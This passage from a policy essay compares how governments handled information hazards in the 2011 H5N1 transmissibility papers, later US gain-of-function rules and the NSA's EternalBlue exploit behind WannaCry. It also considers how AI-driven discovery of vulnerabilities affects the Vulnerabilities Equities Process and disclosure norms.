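Classifying the full papers would have solved the FOIA problem, but it would have kept them from most of the people who needed them. Health agencies in the countries where H5N1 was circulating had the most use for the findings, and their staff did not hold American clearances. These countries had also supplied the viruses, which both teams received through a WHO network, and in May 2011 WHO's members had agreed that countries sharing viruses should receive a share of the benefits. The board's majority feared that other governments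 would see redaction as the United States withholding useful health information, and would cooperate less.

### Surveillance and vaccines against misuse

Supporters of publication argued that laboratories testing samples from sick birds and people could look for the changes the two teams had found. A match would be a warning that a strain was becoming more dangerous and would help officials decide which strains to prepare vaccines against. Supporters also wanted more scientists to examine the problem. In *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*, Zimmer (2011) reported the virologist Vincent Racaniello's argument that the best experiments often come from unknown researchers with a fresh view, whom no official would think to put on a list of approved readers.

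The six dissenters doubted that these benefits would arrive soon. The virus might evolve differently in nature, and laboratories that concentrated on the published changes might miss more important ones. Existing surveillance also could not detect a highly contagious flu virus before it had spread. The possible harm, by contrast, was a pandemic. The dissenters' argument about timing is strong, but surveillance can improve over the years, and it would then need this kind of information.

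Later events have given each side some support. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compiled an inventory of known genetic changes in H5N1 to help laboratories assess new samples, much as the majority had hoped. But such an inventory is of little use if animals aren't being tested, and when the virus entered American dairy cattle, it apparently spread for months before officials confirmed it in March 2024. The effect on vaccines is harder to trace because officials use many kinds of evidence to choose strains.

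Nobody has publicly linked an outbreak or an attack to either paper. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that publication was safe, since few people have had both the skill and the wish to misuse the work. After serious safety lapses at federal laboratories in 2014, the main worry also shifted from misuse to accidents, which redacting a paper does not prevent. Figures that the National Academies cite for 2004 to 2010 also suggest that accidents were the greater concern. Among roughly 10,000 researchers working with the most tightly regulated germs and toxins, there were no reported thefts but 11 laboratory infections, none of them fatal.

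### From review to prohibition

The government issued its first policy on dual-use biology the day before the board's second vote was announced, and later tightened the rules several times.

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| March 2012 | Agencies must review the research they fund on 15 listed germs and toxins if it might have any of seven effects, such as making a germ spread more easily |
| February 2013 | The health department begins special reviews of proposals that could make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals |
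| 2014 | Universities and other institutions must run their own reviews; in October the government pauses funding for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS |
| January 2017 | New guidance recommends review before funding for work on enhanced germs that could cause a pandemic |
| 2024 | A single policy covers both dual-use research and enhanced pandemic germs |
| July 2026 | A new policy replaces all of these reviews and bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" |

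The 2012 policy let agencies ask researchers to redact a paper voluntarily, but by June 2017 no agency had reported doing so. *Nature* decided in 2012 that it would not redact key findings or send them only to selected readers. In 2015 and 2016 it sought technical assessments of six papers that raised dual-use concerns and rejected none of them because of the risk. In April 2012, within weeks of the second vote, the government also narrowed the advisory board's job with a new charter that removed its role in reviewing particular experiments.

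The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) reuses the seven effects from 2012 almost word for word, but applies them to any harmful biological agent instead of a list of 15. The federal government can no longer fund research that aims at one of these effects, or has a substantial risk of causing it, if the research could also have serious consequences for society. An "information hazard" can count as one of these consequences. The seven effects include making a germ spread more easily and changing which species it infects, so the government would probably refuse to fund the 2011 experiments today.

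If a project merely might produce one of the effects, a single independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. Researchers who find that their work may have crossed the line must stop and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report such work, they can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy cannot ban privately funded research, which would take an act of Congress, and it does not let officials censor papers. It only suggests that journals consider stricter review.

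Even supporters of tighter control have criticised the wording. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thought the policy could prove either too lax or too strict in practice. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Officials had suspended 40 projects in 2025 under an earlier presidential order, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat. Those suspensions continue until agencies issue their guidance and set up the new reviews. Others warned that the limits could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Martonicz (2026), in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*

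The policy restricts AI work much less. Researchers can still get federal money to design new biological agents on a computer, unless the project involves a country, institution or person "of concern". The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. An interagency group will monitor developments involving both AI and biology, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported.

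### Deciding before the work begins

The advisory board thought it had been consulted too late. It wrote in March 2012 that institutions should manage dual-use problems early in the research, not when a manuscript is ready for publication. Before the first experiment, NIH could have made the grants conditional on an agreement with both teams about what they would publish and who would hold the rest, but by December 2011 it could only ask for details to be withheld.

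Early decisions have a weakness too, because researchers cannot always predict what they will find. A rule strict enough to cover every surprise would also stop much harmless work. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale, who served on the board, has suggested temporarily slowing access to dangerous findings instead of releasing them freely at once. A delay is easier to enforce than permanent secrecy, but someone must still decide who can read the findings in the meantime.

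People who test AI models for dangerous biological knowledge are in a better position than NIH was, because they write the questions and know in advance which answers would be alarming. Britain's AI Security Institute already outlines its reports before a model arrives. At that stage, testers and developers could also decide which results to publish, which to give only to health agencies, and how to send those restricted results to agencies abroad. They would have to arrange the transfer abroad themselves, because the 2026 policy does not create the secure channel that the board asked for in 2012.

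## The stolen NSA exploit behind WannaCry

In the bird flu case, officials tried to restrict information that other people had produced, but the government often discovers software flaws itself. The NSA looks for flaws in widely used programs so that it can use them to spy. Each flaw it keeps secret also leaves American computers open to anyone else who finds the flaw or steals the exploit. Thieves obtained EternalBlue, an exploit the NSA had built for Microsoft Windows, and it appeared online in 2017.

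### From theft to attack

The NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years, according to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprinted Washington Post story. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to tell Microsoft about. The intelligence it produced, which one former official called "unreal", gave them a strong reason to keep it. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* reported that another former official feared a target who noticed the exploit could use it to attack the whole Defense Department.

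The NSA warned Microsoft in early 2017, after learning that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had its EternalBlue exploit. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April, and on 12 May attackers used a modified version in WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment to unlock them. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

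Defenders had 59 days to install the patch, and for the last 28 days anyone could download the exploit. Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* relays the Post's finding that NSA officials did not tell the public how severe the flaw was. In March, a hospital's computer staff could see that Microsoft had fixed something serious, but they could not see that thieves already had a working exploit for it. The Shadow Brokers would have learned little from a public warning, though it might have led other criminals to study the patch.

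### What happened to the hospitals

WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) describes the damage to the National Health Service (NHS) in England, which was not a specific target. The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. Staff at 34 trusts were locked out of their devices. The other 46 reported no infection but still had problems, often because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices.

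The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,494 appointments, including operations. At least 139 patients lost an urgent appointment for suspected cancer, and five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. Trusts reported no harm to patients, and officials said that no NHS organisation had paid the ransom. That evening a security researcher activated a "kill switch" that stopped the program from locking more devices, which prevented worse disruption.

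Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, so the March patch would have protected them. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had told trusts on 17 March and again on 28 April to install it. But NHS Digital could not force them to act, and the health department had no formal way of checking whether they had. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts, and none had passed.

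Other machines were harder to fix. About 5% of NHS equipment still ran Windows XP, an older system that Microsoft no longer patched. Some of this equipment consisted of MRI scanners and other medical devices with XP built in, which hospitals could not update themselves. Trusts could have isolated these machines from the rest of the network, though staff might then have had to carry results by hand.

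Fortune (2017) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed the American government for "stockpiling" flaws and compared the theft to stealing Tomahawk missiles from the military. The NSA's secrecy was only one cause, since many trusts ignored a patch and two alerts. But if the agency had told Microsoft in 2012, the trusts would have had about five years to install a patch instead of two months. Microsoft still supported Windows XP in 2012, so it would presumably have fixed that too. The NSA would have lost five years of intelligence, whose value outsiders cannot judge.

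### How agencies decide whether to tell the maker

American agencies make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" is government jargon for the interests each agency has at stake. The process covers zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains the steps:

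1. The agency that has the flaw submits a description and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The process's secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and they have five days to explain how either choice would affect their work.
3. If the agencies cannot agree, a review board votes.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency has seven business days to carry it out. Otherwise the board reconsiders the flaw every year, or sooner if the government learns that criminals or foreign adversaries are exploiting it.

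The board can also disclose a flaw to selected organisations only, or limit how agencies use it. Its members include the NSA, the CIA, the military's Cyber Command and the Justice, State, Energy and Homeland Security departments, but no representatives of software companies or the public.

Under its current charter, issued in 2017, the board should put the public's interest and the security of important systems first, unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Members consider how widely the product is used, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage the flaw could do and whether users would install a patch. They also weigh the flaw's intelligence value and the effects on companies and foreign relations.

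Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, doubts that officials can judge the risk reliably. She told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to judge it because other companies build its code into medical devices, banking machines and much else.

Agencies can skip the review for flaws that they bought under a nondisclosure agreement or that a foreign government shared under a memorandum of understanding, but they must still report these flaws to the board's chair. A seller will want a nondisclosure agreement if it plans to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption for purchased flaws is therefore strange from a defender's point of view, because other people certainly know about a flaw with several buyers.

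It is not publicly known whether the board ever considered EternalBlue. The government created the process in 2010, but Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zero Day that until 2013 only the NSA reviewed flaws, and did so internally. If the agency began using EternalBlue in those years, as the Post's account suggests, nobody outside the agency could have objected.

### What the government has made public

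The process itself was classified until 2014. That year researchers discovered Heartbleed, a flaw in software that encrypts web traffic, and Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known of it for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this and, to support its denial, revealed that agencies had a procedure biased towards disclosure. A lawsuit led to the release of the procedure's 2010 charter in 2016.

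On 15 November 2017, six months after WannaCry, the first Trump administration published the new charter. The Washington Times (2017) linked the release to growing concern about the government hoarding exploits and losing hacking tools. The charter listed the participants, criteria and deadlines without identifying any software flaws. The second Trump administration has refused to publish comparable rules for testing AI models.

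Figures took much longer to become public. Officials had often said they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed, but without the total, the public could not tell whether they had kept a handful secret or hundreds. In January 2025 Senator Ron Wyden published the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, including 10 that the board had kept secret in earlier years. The board was considering the other 29 for the first time.

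The appendix does not give the number of flaws kept. If the 29 new disclosures were 90% of that year's new cases, the board kept about three. That number would exclude exempt flaws and would not show how dangerous each kept flaw was. The law requires the office to publish how many of the disclosed flaws vendors had patched, but the office replied that intelligence agencies do not collect this information. The agencies therefore cannot tell whether disclosure led to a fix.

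This annual reporting is the only part of the process written into law. The rest is policy, so a president can change it, although the administration must tell the congressional intelligence committees of any change. Jason Healey of Columbia University told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the default becoming "to keep unless there is a reason to disclose".

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

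Keeping a software flaw secret is much easier to defend if nobody else is likely to find it. In 2017, two teams published estimates of how often others find the same flaw, and their results were quite different.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied about 200 zero-days and their exploits in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. Their data covered 2002 to 2016 and came from an unnamed private source, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. More than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public. A flaw lasted 6.9 years on average before it became public, and each year outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stockpile.

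Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead counted how often different people reported the same flaw in programs such as Google's Chrome browser and Android phone software. Their July version covered more than 4,300 flaws and gave a rediscovery rate of 15% to 20% within a year, according to Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, then acknowledged two mistakes. The revised October paper gives lower figures.

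| | RAND | Herr and colleagues, revised |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | Secret ones with working exploits | Ones that people had reported |
| What counts as rediscovery | Someone else finds the flaw and makes it public | Someone else reports the same flaw |
| Result | 5.7% a year | 12.7% overall; 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android |
| Who goes uncounted | Finders who keep quiet | Finders who keep quiet |

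The flaws RAND studied are more like those an intelligence agency keeps than the Chrome and Android flaws are. Many people search Chrome and Android at the same time, often for rewards, so duplicate discoveries are more likely there. But RAND's figure probably understates the danger, because a foreign spy agency that found one of the flaws would not have announced it. Herr and Ablon (2017) also warned in their joint slides, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, that the rate depends heavily on the period examined. At a constant 5.7% a year, for example, the chance that an outsider finds and discloses a particular flaw within five years is about 25%.

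The policy conclusions depend on the estimated rediscovery rate. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argues that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, a board acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose. Trey Herr, discussing his team's original, higher figures, told CyberScoop that agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine each more aggressively. Neither rate includes theft, which is how the NSA lost EternalBlue. An agency could be right that nobody else would find a flaw and still cause a disaster by failing to guard the exploit.

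### When everyone has the same tools

Both studies describe a time when people did most of the searching. By spring 2026, programmers who maintain open-source software were receiving reports of the same AI-found flaws from several people at once. In the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Greg KH (2026) wrote that separate groups were reporting identical flaws in Linux within the few days it took to fix them. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated in the same discussion that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs were reported more than once.

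In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that flaws found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". Reports to the project's private security list had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day within two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. Linux developers now treat flaws found by AI as public from the start, because different researchers find them "often on the same day", according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. They still ask for the code that demonstrates a flaw to be sent privately.

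These are maintainers' impressions, mostly about code that anyone can read and search with the same public models. A flaw that only an unreleased model can find may stay secret longer. However, Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* notes that the security company Aisle replicated many of Anthropic's published Mythos examples with smaller public models. Replication is weaker evidence than independent discovery, because a flaw is easier to find after someone has described it.

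AI also makes disclosure riskier for people who are slow to update. Bagnall pointed out that language models can help attackers work out an exploit from a patch or an announcement, so it matters more that everyone patches at the same time. In *Documentation*, a thread on the Linux mailing list, a developer objected to immediate disclosure because it draws attention to a flaw that attackers might otherwise miss.

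So far, the attack data are less alarming than the number of discoveries. The security company VulnCheck identified 1,061 published flaws that AI had helped find in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws, CyberScoop reported. A VulnCheck researcher said AI was for now helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

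But attacks are coming sooner. According to Joos (2026), the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80 in a year among flaws that attackers exploit. Many NHS trusts had not installed the Windows patch after 59 days. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that monthly disclosures doubled in 2026 and that half of the flaws AI discovers let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer.

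AI therefore weakens the case for keeping any particular flaw secret, because others are more likely to find it. An agency with a capable model also loses less by disclosing a flaw, since it can look for a replacement. But the ability to find many flaws could also tempt the agency to keep hundreds of them. The review board could not easily supervise that many, because it was designed to discuss flaws one at a time. Joos reports that Project Glasswing alone produced more than 23,000 findings, of which only 126 had led to published entries.

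### Flaws that AI finds in government tests

A government test of a model can also uncover flaws in commercial software. For example, some of the weaknesses that Mythos found in classified systems may also be in products that hospitals use. The VEP appears to apply, because it covers flaws that the government or its contractors discover. But agencies often test models under confidentiality agreements with the developer. The exemption Zero Day describes is for purchased flaws, so it should not cover a test, but officials might try to apply it anyway. The agreements are unpublished, and so are the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA has to pass on what a model finds during a test.

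Public proposals have been more general. The article on Schneier's site calls for sharing as much information as possible and for internationally coordinated frameworks. CEPA, a think tank, observes that when a private company controls the model, people disagree about who should decide whether, when and to whom to disclose. Neither sets a rule for flaws found in government tests.

The Linux developers' rule could be adapted for this purpose. Agencies would assume that other people can find any flaw a model finds, and would report it to the software's maker unless they could show otherwise. Before asking to keep a flaw secret, an agency could run public models on the same code. If one found the flaw, the agency would have little reason to treat it as secret. If none did, the board could approve a short delay and repeat the check whenever a stronger model came out, instead of waiting a year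 for the next review.
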